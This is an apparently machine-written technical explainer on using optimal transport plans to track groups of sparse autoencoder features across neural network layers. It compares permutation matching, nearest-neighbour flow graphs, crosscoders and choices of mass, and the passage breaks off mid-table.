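# Optimal transport for tracking groups of features between neural network layers

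## Features, layers and transport plans

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that finds the most efficient way to turn one arrangement of mass into another. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, use it to match features between layers. They can break the activity at each layer into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, but this does not show which features at one layer correspond to which at the next. Optimal transport produces a table of links, called the transport plan, in which one feature may correspond to several others in definite proportions.

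### Layers and dictionaries

A language model is a stack of layers. It cuts its text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, often a few thousand numbers long, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace this vector. It computes an update and adds it on:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \text{update}^{(\ell)}$$

The update may also depend on the vectors of other tokens, which is how information moves between tokens. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to the stream, whatever layer 5 added remains at layer 6 unless layer 6 adds something that cancels it. This gives some reason to expect a concept at one layer to have a recognisable counterpart at the next, but doesn't guarantee it, since a layer can also overwrite, refine or combine what it receives.

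A feature, as the word is used here, is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, for instance "the text is about Texas". Features rarely line up with single coordinates of the stream: one coordinate tends to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The usual tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, write its two halves, with slightly different letters, as

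$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, takes the layer's vector $x$ and produces a much longer vector $z$ of activations. The function $\sigma$ keeps $z$ sparse, for example by setting all but the largest few entries to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each nonzero activation by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and sums the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts the weights until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ even though few entries of $z$ are nonzero.

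Each entry of $z$ and its decoder column make up one latent. The latent's activation function determines when it fires, and when it fires, it adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction. The latents of one SAE form its dictionary. A latent may capture one feature, a fragment of one, or nothing that a person could name, so "latent" and "feature" are not interchangeable.

Researchers commonly train a separate SAE for each layer, so latent 4,012 at layer 5 has no special relation to latent 4,012 at layer 6. Shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of its $W_{\text{dec}}$ in the same order changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. All orderings therefore score equally well in training, and which one appears depends on the random initial weights and other chance details of the run. Even two SAEs of the same layer will have their latents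 in different orders if their initial weights differ. Reordering the latents can't always make two layers' dictionaries match, because the dictionaries may differ in size or divide similar activity into latents differently.

The problem is to find where a group of features goes in the next layer. A concept group here means any set of latents, neurons or activation clusters in one layer that a researcher treats as one unit. Groups are of practical interest because, as Cao and colleagues point out, a feature circuit (a causal graph that connects features from all of a model's layers) may contain hundreds of nodes, and researchers often merge similar nodes by hand into "supernodes" to make it legible. A method for following groups across layers must be able to represent one group dividing in two, or two groups joining. Matching each item to its single most similar counterpart, the obvious first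 approach, cannot represent a division.

### The transport problem

Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, trace the mathematics to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move piles of material into holes with the least effort. Monge's version requires everything at one location to travel to the same destination, so two piles may end up in one hole, but one pile may not be divided between two. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, note that no valid map exists when there are more destinations than sources, because some source would have to serve two of them. Monge's rule would be a serious flaw in a method for tracking concepts, because it would show merges but not splits, and reading the layers in the opposite order would swap which of the two is visible.

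Leonid Kantorovich removed the rule in 1942 by letting each source divide its mass. His formulation is the one that matters here. Take $n$ items in one layer and $m$ items in another. The problem needs these ingredients:

- a mass $a_j \geq 0$ for each item $j$ of the first layer and a mass $b_k \geq 0$ for each item $k$ of the second, with each set of masses summing to one;
- a ground cost $C_{jk}$, the price of sending one unit of mass from $j$ to $k$, which should be low when the two items are alike.

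A transport plan is a table $P$ of non-negative numbers whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the mass that goes from $j$ to $k$. Its rows must sum to the masses of the first layer and its columns to those of the second. Among all such tables, the optimal plan has the lowest total price:

$$\min_{P \geq 0} \sum_{j,k} C_{jk} P_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k$$

Peyré and Cuturi illustrate the problem with deliveries from $n$ warehouses to $m$ factories. An operator stores raw material in the warehouses, each factory needs a set amount of it, and a transport company charges a fixed rate per unit for each route. The operator wants the cheapest delivery schedule. The total cost and the constraints are linear in $P$, so this is a linear program, and exact solvers exist. There may be more than one cheapest schedule.

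At least one admissible plan always exists, the product plan $P_{jk} = a_j b_k$, which divides each source's mass among all the destinations in proportion to their masses. This plan ignores the costs, so it gives no information about which concepts correspond. It is still useful to recognise because one popular method of computing plans tends towards it.

Dividing a row of the plan by its mass $a_j$ gives the transported fractions, the share of item $j$ that goes to each counterpart. Biologists use the same construction to follow populations of cells. Single-cell sequencing observes different cells at each collection time, so they use a plan to link the population at one time to the population at the next. Peyré (2025) warns in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that an entry of such a plan is a soft ancestor–descendant mass, not evidence that anyone observed the same cell twice. The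 same warning applies to layers, because the latents of two SAEs are different objects and an entry of the plan is a weighted proposal that they correspond. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) call the plan a "soft correspondence" in *PLOT* for the same reason, although they match the variables of an abstract causal model to places inside a network rather than features to features.

### An example with animals

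Suppose a layer holds three concept groups, "animals" with mass 0.5, "places" with 0.3 and "punctuation" with 0.2. The next layer holds four: "pets" with 0.3, "wild animals" with 0.2, "places" with 0.3 and "punctuation" with 0.2. Let the cost be 0.2 from "animals" to either of the two animal groups, 0.1 between groups of the same name, and 1 for every other pair. All of these numbers are invented. The optimal plan is:

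| | pets | wild animals | places | punctuation | row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| places | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| punctuation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| column sum | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

Its total cost is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.15. No plan has a lower total cost, because moving a unit of mass from "animals" costs at least 0.2 and moving one from either of the other two groups costs at least 0.1. Dividing the first row by 0.5 gives the transported fractions for "animals", which are 60% to "pets" and 40% to "wild animals".

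The 60% comes from the masses of the groups. The costs can't explain it, since "pets" and "wild animals" are equally far from "animals". Doubling the cost of moving mass from "animals" to "wild animals" to 0.4 doesn't change the plan, because "wild animals" must still receive a mass of 0.2 and "animals" is still by far the lowest-cost source. But if "pets" and "wild animals" swap masses, the row becomes 40% and 60%. In this example, the costs determine which groups are linked and the masses determine the proportions. A statement like "60% of the concept went to pets" therefore depends heavily on what the researcher chose mass to measure.

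Plans can also be chained across layers. If the plan into a third layer sends half of "pets" to a group called "dogs", then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of "animals" reaches "dogs" by that route. This is done by multiplying the matrices of transported fractions, and Peyré describes biologists using the same method to get lineages across several collection times. The multiplication treats all the mass in "pets" as mixed, so if "pets" had also received mass from a group about household objects, half of that mass would go to "dogs" too. The chained plan has the correct row and column sums, but it may not be the optimal plan between the first and third layers, so comparing distant layers directly can give a different result.

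### When the plan is one-to-one

The assignment problem, an older and simpler relative of optimal transport, is to pair each of $n$ agents with a different one of $n$ tasks at the lowest total cost. Trying every pairing is impractical, since Peyré and Cuturi mention that 70 items already allow more than $10^{100}$ pairings. Assignment is a special case of transport. If both sides have the same number of items and every item has mass $1/n$, then some optimal transport plan is a one-to-one assignment, with a single non-zero entry in each row and column.

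This result relies on the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, and an argument with loops shows why it holds. Multiplying the optimal plan by $n$ makes every row and column sum to one. Suppose some entry then lies strictly between zero and one. Its row must contain another fractional entry, or the row could not sum to one, and the same is true of its column. We can therefore step alternately along rows and columns through fractional entries until we return to a place already visited, which closes a loop. Adding a small amount to every second entry around the loop and subtracting it from the entries between leaves all row and column sums unchanged. The total cost also stays the same, because otherwise either this change or its reverse would lower it, which is impossible when the plan is already optimal. We can then increase the change until some entry reaches zero. Repeating the procedure removes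 every fraction.

If a researcher gives every latent equal mass in two dictionaries of equal size and solves the balanced problem exactly, the solution is a one-to-one matching, apart from ties. This is awkward for feature tracking, because such a matching cannot show splits or merges even when they are real. Exact balanced transport adds something to plain assignment only when the masses or the numbers of items differ.

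Peyré illustrates the role of the masses by cutting each one into equal units and treating each unit as a separate item. In the example, with units of 0.1, the first layer becomes five copies of "animals", three of "places" and two of "punctuation", and the second becomes three copies of "pets", two of "wild animals", three of "places" and two of "punctuation". The problem then becomes an ordinary assignment of ten items to ten items. Three of the "animals" copies pair with "pets" and two with "wild animals". Regrouping the copies gives the plan in the table, including the split of "animals".

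Even with unequal masses, exact plans can be sparse. When all the masses are positive, some optimal plan has at most $n + m - 1$ non-zero entries. In the example, this limit is six, and the plan has four. For two dictionaries of 16,000 latents each, the limit is just under 32,000 non-zero entries in a table of 256 million, or fewer than two counterparts per latent on average. This sparsity makes exact plans easy to read, but the solver will return only a few links per latent whether or not the true correspondence is that sparse.

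### The Wasserstein distance

So far the total cost has only served to pick out the best plan. It can also be the quantity of interest. Suppose the items on both sides sit in one common space, with a distance $D_{jk}$ between any two of them, and let the cost be that distance raised to some power $p \geq 1$. The $p$-th root of the minimum cost is then the $p$-Wasserstein distance:

$$W_p(a, b) = \Big( \min_{P} \sum_{j,k} D_{jk}^{\,p}\, P_{jk} \Big)^{1/p}$$

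where $P$ ranges over the admissible plans. Peyré and Cuturi prove that it behaves as a distance should. It is the same in both directions, it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. Between two single points it reduces to the ordinary distance between them. The common space is a real requirement. A table of costs between two layers does not by itself make the minimum a distance, and for spaces without shared coordinates there is a variant, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances inside each space.

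The plan shows which items correspond, while the distance measures how far apart the two distributions are overall. Work on features uses both, sometimes at different levels, and they are easy to confuse. Cao and colleagues represent a single feature as a distribution over the contexts where it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires. They measure how different two features are by the Wasserstein distance between their distributions, so their plans are between contexts. Each such distance could serve as one entry, $C_{jk}$, in the cost table of a larger plan between features.

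### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn iteration

Exact solvers get slow as the tables grow. Seyedi and colleagues put the classic algorithm for the assignment problem at about $n^3$ operations, which is a lot for dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents. The common remedy is to change the problem slightly, by adding a term that rewards spread-out plans:

$$\min_{P} \sum_{j,k} C_{jk} P_{jk} - \varepsilon H(P), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,(\log P_{jk} - 1)$$

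under the same constraints on rows and columns. $H$ is the entropy of the plan, which is larger the more evenly the mass lies across the table, and $\varepsilon > 0$ sets how much this counts. The idea has a history outside machine learning. Exact plans rely on a few routes, real traffic does not, and transport planners added the entropy term to get forecasts that looked more like the roads.

The new problem has exactly one solution, and its form is remarkably simple. Every entry is a product of three factors, $P_{jk} = u_j K_{jk} v_k$, where $K_{jk} = e^{-C_{jk}/\varepsilon}$ is large for cheap pairs and tiny for expensive ones. Only the row factors $u$ and the column factors $v$ are unknown, $n + m$ numbers in place of $n \times m$. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by correcting the rows and the columns in turn:

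1. Compute $K$ from the costs, and set every $v_k$ to 1.
2. Correct the rows: set $u_j = a_j / \sum_k K_{jk} v_k$. Every row of the table now has the right sum, and the columns in general do not.
3. Correct the columns: set $v_k = b_k / \sum_j K_{jk} u_j$. The columns are now right, and the rows are slightly off again.
4. Repeat the two corrections until both errors fall below a chosen tolerance, then read off $P$.

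In the animals example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the first row correction sends 0.246 from "animals" to each of "pets" and "wild animals". The split is even because the two costs are equal and the second layer's masses have not been used yet. Both columns then sum to 0.251, but "pets" should sum to 0.3 and "wild animals" to 0.2. The column correction therefore raises the "pets" entry to 0.294 and lowers the "wild animals" entry to 0.196. The "animals" row now sums to 0.498 instead of 0.5. Further rounds close this gap slowly (the second removes only about 7% of it) because very little mass passes between the animal groups and the rest of the table.

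The finished plan differs from the exact one by an amount that depends on $\varepsilon$. For the row "animals" the transported fractions are:

| $\varepsilon$ | pets | wild animals | places | punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact plan) | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 58.8% | 39.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 26.5% | 19.5% | 14.2% |
| towards infinity | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The last row is the product plan, which does not depend on the costs. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the solution approaches an exact optimal plan, and if several exact plans tie, it approaches the one with the highest entropy. An item with two equally good counterparts may therefore be split between them, even when a one-to-one assignment would have the same total cost. For any positive $\varepsilon$, every entry of the plan is positive. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the plan sends a third of "animals" to "places" and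 "punctuation" because of the smoothing, not because of anything in the network.

Whether $\varepsilon$ is large depends on the scale of the costs, since only the ratio $C_{jk}/\varepsilon$ enters the calculation. A value of 0.2 has a mild effect when costs run from 0.1 to 1, but would remove almost all structure if they ran from 0.001 to 0.01. A reported $\varepsilon$ is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the costs. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give sharper plans but need more rounds of correction, although each correction needs only one matrix-vector multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

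### Unbalanced transport

Everything above is balanced transport, which must deliver all the mass on both sides. A concept with no counterpart in the next layer still has to go somewhere, and this is one way a plan can show a split that never happened. Unbalanced transport replaces the strict row and column sums with penalties. In its most common form it reads

$$\min_{P \geq 0} \sum_{j,k} C_{jk} P_{jk} + \tau_1\, \mathrm{KL}(r \,|\, a) + \tau_2\, \mathrm{KL}(c \,|\, b)$$

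where $r$ and $c$ are the row sums and column sums of $P$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(r\,|\,a) = \sum_j \big( r_j \log (r_j/a_j) - r_j + a_j \big)$, is zero when the sums match the masses and grows as they part. The strengths $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set the price of a mismatch on each side. When both are very large and the two layers have equal total mass, the balanced problem returns. When they are small, it is cheaper to leave mass where it is than to send it to a distant counterpart.

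With the entropy term added, Sinkhorn's algorithm still works if we raise the ratio for $u_j$ in step 2 to the power $\tau_1/(\tau_1 + \varepsilon)$ and the ratio for $v_k$ in step 3 to the power $\tau_2/(\tau_2 + \varepsilon)$. The two sides can also be treated differently. Chang and colleagues keep the sums strict for their abstract variables, each of which must be matched to a place in the network, and relax them for the candidate places, most of which may be irrelevant. In an unbalanced plan, the fractions in a row, measured against the original mass $a_j$, need not add up to 100%, and any shortfall is unmatched mass.

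## Matching features one by one

Researchers first linked latents across layers by giving each latent a single partner, or by linking any two latents that were similar enough. These methods are simpler than transport, and their failures show what a transport plan has to do better.

### Permutations

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat matching as an assignment problem. Their method, SAE Match, assumes that two layers may have much the same latents in a different order, and looks for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Write $d_j$ for the decoder direction of latent $j$ in one layer and $e_k$ for that of latent $k$ in the other. SAE Match picks the permutation $\pi$ that minimises

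$$\sum_j \| d_j - e_{\pi(j)} \|^2 = \sum_j \|d_j\|^2 + \sum_k \|e_k\|^2 - 2 \sum_j d_j \cdot e_{\pi(j)}$$

Every permutation uses every latent exactly once, so the first two sums on the right are the same for all permutations. Only the last sum depends on $\pi$, so the best permutation maximizes the total inner product. This is exact balanced transport with equal masses and squared distance as the ground cost, and it can be computed from the weights without any text.

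Plain decoder directions leave out how strongly a latent fires. The SAEs in this study use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold $\theta_j$ and sets its activation to zero unless it exceeds that threshold. The residual stream's vectors get longer with depth, and the thresholds rise with them, while the decoder directions keep similar lengths. Balagansky and colleagues therefore "fold" the thresholds into the weights. They divide each latent's encoder weights and bias by $\theta_j$, multiply its decoder direction by $\theta_j$ and set the threshold to one. The activation shrinks by the same factor by which the direction grows, so the reconstruction stays the same. A folded direction is as long as the smallest contribution its latent makes when it fires. If the original directions have unit length, the solver now maximises

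$$\sum_j \theta_j\, \theta'_{\pi(j)} \cos(d_j, e_{\pi(j)})$$

where $\theta'$ are the second layer's thresholds. Latents with high thresholds count for more, and the solver tends to pair them with each other.

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and public SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. The researchers matched latents on encoder weights, decoder weights and biases together. Using only the decoder worked about as well, but using only the encoder worked badly. To judge the matches, they had GPT-4o mini compare automatically generated descriptions of the paired latents, with about 1,600 ratings per experiment. Folding improved these ratings and made matched latents more likely to fire together. It also lowered the squared error, but that proves little, because the researchers measured the error on the folded weights, and folded matching directly minimises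 that error.

A later test gives less support for folding. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested it on layers 14 and 15 of the same model in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. Folding helped them rescale activations carried from one layer to the next, but it had almost no effect on finding the permutation unless they also matched on the encoder biases.

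Match quality depends strongly on depth. GPT-4o mini judged almost no matched pairs in the first layers to have the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. From there, a latent's similarity to its matches in later layers declined gradually over about five layers. Chained permutations did about as well as direct ones over short distances, but their results diverged over longer ones.

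The SAEs cause part of the trouble in the early layers. The average number of active latents per token is 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 in layers 0 to 4, but stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. A permutation sends each active latent to exactly one partner, so it can't turn 141 active latents at layer 2 into 59 at layer 3. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even counts, the matches predicted the next layer's vectors better. They also tried five levels of sparsity at layers 20 and 21, and found that the share of variance the matches explained peaked at around 70 active latents per token. With fewer, the SAEs reconstruct the stream poorly, and they suggest that wrong matches add noise when there are more than 100.

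### Skipping a layer

If the matches are right, they should let the model skip a layer. Balagansky and colleagues encoded the stream at one layer, reordered the activations with the permutation, decoded them with the next layer's SAE, and passed the result on as if the next layer had run. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's prediction loss only slightly.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of what the residual stream holds at one layer is still there at the next. The researchers ran a control in which they passed on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching. Folded matching did only as well as this control in later layers, and worse in early layers. In the sparsity experiment at layers 20 and 21, matching raised the loss by more than the control did. So the test shows that partners point in similar directions, which is what the solver had optimised.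 It is not evidence that the permutation captures what the skipped layer computes.

The solver also gives every latent a partner, whether or not a real counterpart exists. Each pair's squared error helps identify poor matches. Between layers 19 and 20, pairs with a low error tended to have similar meanings, while pairs with a high error did not. A researcher can discard the pairs with the highest error, but this leaves their latents unlinked. Balagansky and colleagues say that some features do not fit one-to-one matching.

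### Nearest neighbours and flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues drop the requirement that partners be unique. Their method, often called Feature Flow, compares a latent's decoder direction with every direction in another SAE and takes the one with the highest cosine similarity. Each search is independent, so several latents can have the same partner.

One method traces features backwards to find where they came from. For a latent at a layer's output, it finds the closest match by cosine similarity in each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the attention module (which moves information between tokens) and the output of the MLP module (which processes each token separately). If only the residual stream has a close match, the feature was probably there already. If a module has one as well, the layer probably modified the feature. If only a module has one, the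 feature may be new. If all three similarities are low, cosine similarity doesn't show where the latent came from.

Repeating the search layer by layer gives a flow graph. One graph starts from a latent about particle physics at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, and nearly all the descriptions back to layer 8 mention particle physics. At layer 7, the closest match in the stream has a similarity of only 0.30, while an MLP latent about datasets and classification reaches 0.82. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that the MLP added something to an existing feature. At layer 0, the graph reaches a latent about neglect and care in family relationships. The rule's weakness is that a nearest neighbour always exists, so the chain continues back to the first layer even if the concept is not present there. In one steering experiment, the researchers cut each graph where similarity to the previous layer's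 stream fell below 0.5. That cutoff would end the physics chain at layer 17, where the similarity is 0.48, although the descriptions on both sides of the cut concern particle physics.

The links carry some information about causes. At layers 6, 12 and 18, Laptev and colleagues removed a matched predecessor's contribution and checked whether the later latent still fired. Removing the closest match switched the latent off far more often than removing a random one of the five closest. This is partly expected, because subtracting a direction from the stream weakens any latent that responds to a similar direction. When a latent had matches in both the stream and a module, the researchers usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. They also repeated the prediction test between layers 14 and 15 with several kinds of link. Nearest neighbours by cosine explained more variance than any of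 the permutations, so the one-to-one restriction seems to make the predictions worse.

They then used the graphs for steering, strengthening or weakening latents to change what the model writes. In one experiment they chose ten latents about physics, traced their flow graphs and weakened the matched latents while Gemma continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated the continuations from 0 to 5 for topic and for coherence. Weakening latents across many layers gave a better combined score than weakening the original ten alone. Results were more mixed when they promoted four themes, each traced from one latent at layer 12. Strengthening latents across several layers usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent. Each of the two tasks used a single prompt. The results suggest that flow graphs help find latents worth steering,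 but strengthening several similar latents at once would probably promote a theme even if the links between them were wrong.

### Links from activations

Decoder directions are not the only basis for a link. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compare when latents fire. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, and scored all 6 billion or so pairs of latents in adjacent layers. Two of their measures are symmetric: the Pearson correlation of the activations, and Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The other two have a direction. For an earlier latent $u$ and a later latent $v$,

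$$\text{sufficiency} = P(v \text{ fires} \mid u \text{ fires}), \qquad \text{necessity} = P(u \text{ fires} \mid v \text{ fires})$$

Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passing through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer is at least 0.95. For example, a latent for panic has a close successor at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in later layers. This seems to conflict with the Gemma results, where matches improve with depth, though the models, SAEs and criteria all differ. The threshold is also strict. If a rarely active latent split evenly into two that never fire together, its correlation with each would be only about 0.71, so it would count as having disappeared. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the stream that the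 next SAE fails to reconstruct, but did not find them, and suggest that they may have split or merged.

Some later latents look like near-Boolean combinations of earlier ones. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 almost never fires without two latents at layer 1, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate, and they find OR-like cases through sufficiency. However, the necessity scores show only that both earlier latents fire whenever the later one does, and a true AND also requires the later one to fire whenever both earlier ones do. Similarly, in the OR-like cases, the later latent might also fire when neither earlier one does, which a true OR would not allow.

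To find larger patterns, the researchers used community detection, which finds clusters of densely linked nodes. In some clusters, the later latents are more specialised. For example, one cluster has a latent at layer 2 that responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a latent at layer 4 that responds mainly to evidence in court. The clusters are close to concept groups but not always clean, and one mixes the names Allen and Adams. These findings are correlational. When the researchers switched off earlier latents, later latents with higher similarity scores changed more on average, but the relationship was weak.

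### What each rule can represent

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose that "animals" splits into "pets" and "wild animals", while "direct speech" and "according to" merge into "attribution". The invented cosine similarities are:

| | pets | wild animals | attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| direct speech | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| according to | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

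The rules then give these links:

| Rule | Links |
|---|---|
| Permutation | animals–pets, direct speech–attribution, according to–wild animals |
| Nearest neighbour, forwards | animals–pets, direct speech–attribution, according to–attribution |
| Nearest neighbour, backwards | animals–pets, animals–wild animals, direct speech–attribution |
| Every pair above 0.5 | all four correct links |

The permutation misses both the split and the merge, and it wrongly links "according to" with "wild animals" because those are the two latents left over. Searching forwards finds the merge but not the split. Searching backwards, as Feature Flow does, finds the split but leaves "according to" unmatched. Taking several neighbours per latent relaxes the limit of one match each, but the researcher then has to decide in advance how many links each latent gets.

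A threshold allows any pattern of links, including none. But it gives no proportions, and the pattern depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. A cutoff of 0.65 would remove the merge in the example.

With equal masses, exact balanced transport would return the same wrong permutation. With one minus the cosine as the cost, it finds all four correct links if the masses are, for example, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first layer and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the second.

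### Dictionaries trained to correspond

Matching is necessary only because researchers train each layer's dictionary separately. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this by using one set of latents for several layers. A crosscoder reads from all of these layers and reconstructs each one, and every latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer. Latent 4,012, for example, is therefore the same latent in all of them. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes crosscoders as a cross-layer variant of the SAE that makes it possible to track features through the model.

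A crosscoder latent can't change what it responds to from one layer to the next. It has one activation per token, shared by all the layers, so it can't be broad at layer 5 and narrow at layer 6. If "animals" splits into "pets" and "wild animals", the crosscoder needs a separate latent for each of the three, with decoder vectors that are long at some layers and short at others. The dictionary doesn't link the broad latent to the narrow ones, so the researcher has a new matching problem. A crosscoder also requires a new training run, whereas the matching methods work on existing SAEs.

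Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a dictionary for each layer but train its latents to predict the active latents of the next. They then estimate how strongly each latent's decoder direction would drive each latent in the next layer, and scale the absolute values so that each earlier latent's weights sum to one. These weights resemble transported fractions, but the method does not fix the total each later latent receives. Averaged over eight language models, the five largest weights make up 22% of the total for ordinary SAEs, 37% for crosscoders and 54% for the new method.

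Kaneko and colleagues followed individual latents in GPT-2 Large along the largest weights. A latent for speech splits into one for content and one for attribution, with weights of 0.22 and 0.18. Elsewhere, two attribution latents share a successor, and a latent for local syntax gradually loses its successor as its largest weight falls from 0.17 to 0.07. These are only a few chains, and even in the split, the two successors together account for only 40% of the speech latent's weight.

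High concentration is also easy to produce. When Kaneko and colleagues trained a direct table of links between latents, the top five weights held 77% of the weight. Yet the earlier layer's scores predicted only 31% of the variance in the next layer's, compared with 59% for their main method and 32% for assuming that the stream does not change between layers. Ordinary SAEs average 31% on the same measure and crosscoders 41%, so the slow change of the residual stream could account for about all the predictability measured between separately trained dictionaries.

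## What carries the mass, and how features become groups

In the example above, transport found all four correct links only because the latents had suitable masses. With equal masses, it returned the same wrong pairs as a permutation did. A researcher therefore has to decide what the masses measure before computing a plan, and this choice affects every percentage in it.

### Equal mass for every unit

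The simplest choice gives every unit in a layer the same mass. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, use it to compare the neurons of two networks that differ in size. They run both networks on the same inputs and record each neuron's responses as a vector, its tuning curve. Let $x_j$ be the tuning curves of the $n$ neurons in one network and $y_k$ those of the $m$ neurons in the other. The soft matching distance is

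$$d = \Big( \min_{P \geq 0} \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, \|x_j - y_k\|^2 \Big)^{1/2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k P_{jk} = \tfrac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = \tfrac{1}{m}$$

This is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds of equally weighted points, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The points lie in the space of responses to the shared inputs, so the networks' internal coordinates don't have to match, and the same definition would work for two layers of one network. When $n = m$, an optimal plan is a one-to-one matching. The distance compares distributions of tuning curves regardless of how many neurons there are, so it is zero if the second network consists of two copies of each neuron in the first.

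If the tuning curves have mean zero and unit length, the inner product $x_j \cdot y_k$ is the correlation between the two neurons. The plan that minimises the distance also maximises $\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, x_j \cdot y_k$, which Khosla and Williams call the soft matching correlation score.

They compare this score with the average similarity between each neuron and its nearest neighbour, using three small networks. X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while Z has six and includes a match for every neuron in X and Y. By nearest neighbours, X and Z score 1, Y and Z score 1, and X and Y score 0, so a wide layer can look similar to layers that have nothing in common with each other. Soft matching gives Z a score of 0.5 with both X and Y, because half of Z's mass has no counterpart in X and the other half has none in Y.

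The score is reasonable, but the plan behind it would mislead anyone tracking features. Each neuron in X sends half of its mass to its match in Z and half to an unrelated neuron, so the plan shows three feature splits that did not occur.

If the latents within each dictionary have equal mass, a difference in size between the dictionaries produces such splits. When one dictionary has 16,000 latents and the next has 32,000, every latent in the first has to supply at least two in the second. Between two dictionaries of 100 latents, a standard exact solver returns 100 links, one per latent. Removing just one latent from either dictionary raises the number of links to 198.

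### From neurons to latents

Neurons are awkward units because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and each neuron responds to several. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how this affects matching. Suppose one network has a neuron for each feature, while each neuron in the other mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally. The best match then has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features, although both networks represent the same features.

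They tested this on toy networks that squeeze 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. At each size, they trained two networks from different random starting weights, trained an SAE on each, and applied soft matching to the latents. The latents scored much higher than the neurons at the two larger sizes, but lower at the smallest, where the two networks had few features in common.

Longon and colleagues then tested two image classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, comparing the same layer in two copies of each that were trained from different starting weights. Latents scored higher than neurons at both transformer layers tested and at the deep layer of ResNet50, but lower at ResNet50's intermediate layer. They suggest that the features at that layer may already be fairly separate, so the SAEs' errors outweigh the benefit of separating them further. In real networks, they could not check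 whether the SAEs had recovered shared features or built new ones.

SAE errors also showed up when linear regression, which predicts each unit from a weighted mixture of many others, replaced soft matching. Using latents on both sides lowered the score everywhere except in the largest toy model. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) found higher regression scores for latents than for raw activity in simulations with known features. Using latents as units therefore seems to help soft matching more often than not, but how much depends on the SAEs. None of these experiments tracks features from one layer to the next.

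### Energy as mass

With equal masses, a latent that fires on every page counts no more than one that fires once in a million tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, instead weight each latent by its energy, the mean of its squared activation:

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j(x)^2\big], \qquad a_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$, and the average is over a chosen body of text. The decoder directions have unit length, so $w_j$ is the mean squared length of the vector that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction. If a direction doesn't have unit length, we can divide it by its length and multiply the activation by the same length, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

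Because energy squares the activation, it favours latents that fire strongly. These three invented latents show how much the choice matters:

| Latent | Fires on | Activation when firing | Equal mass | Mass by frequency | Mass by energy |
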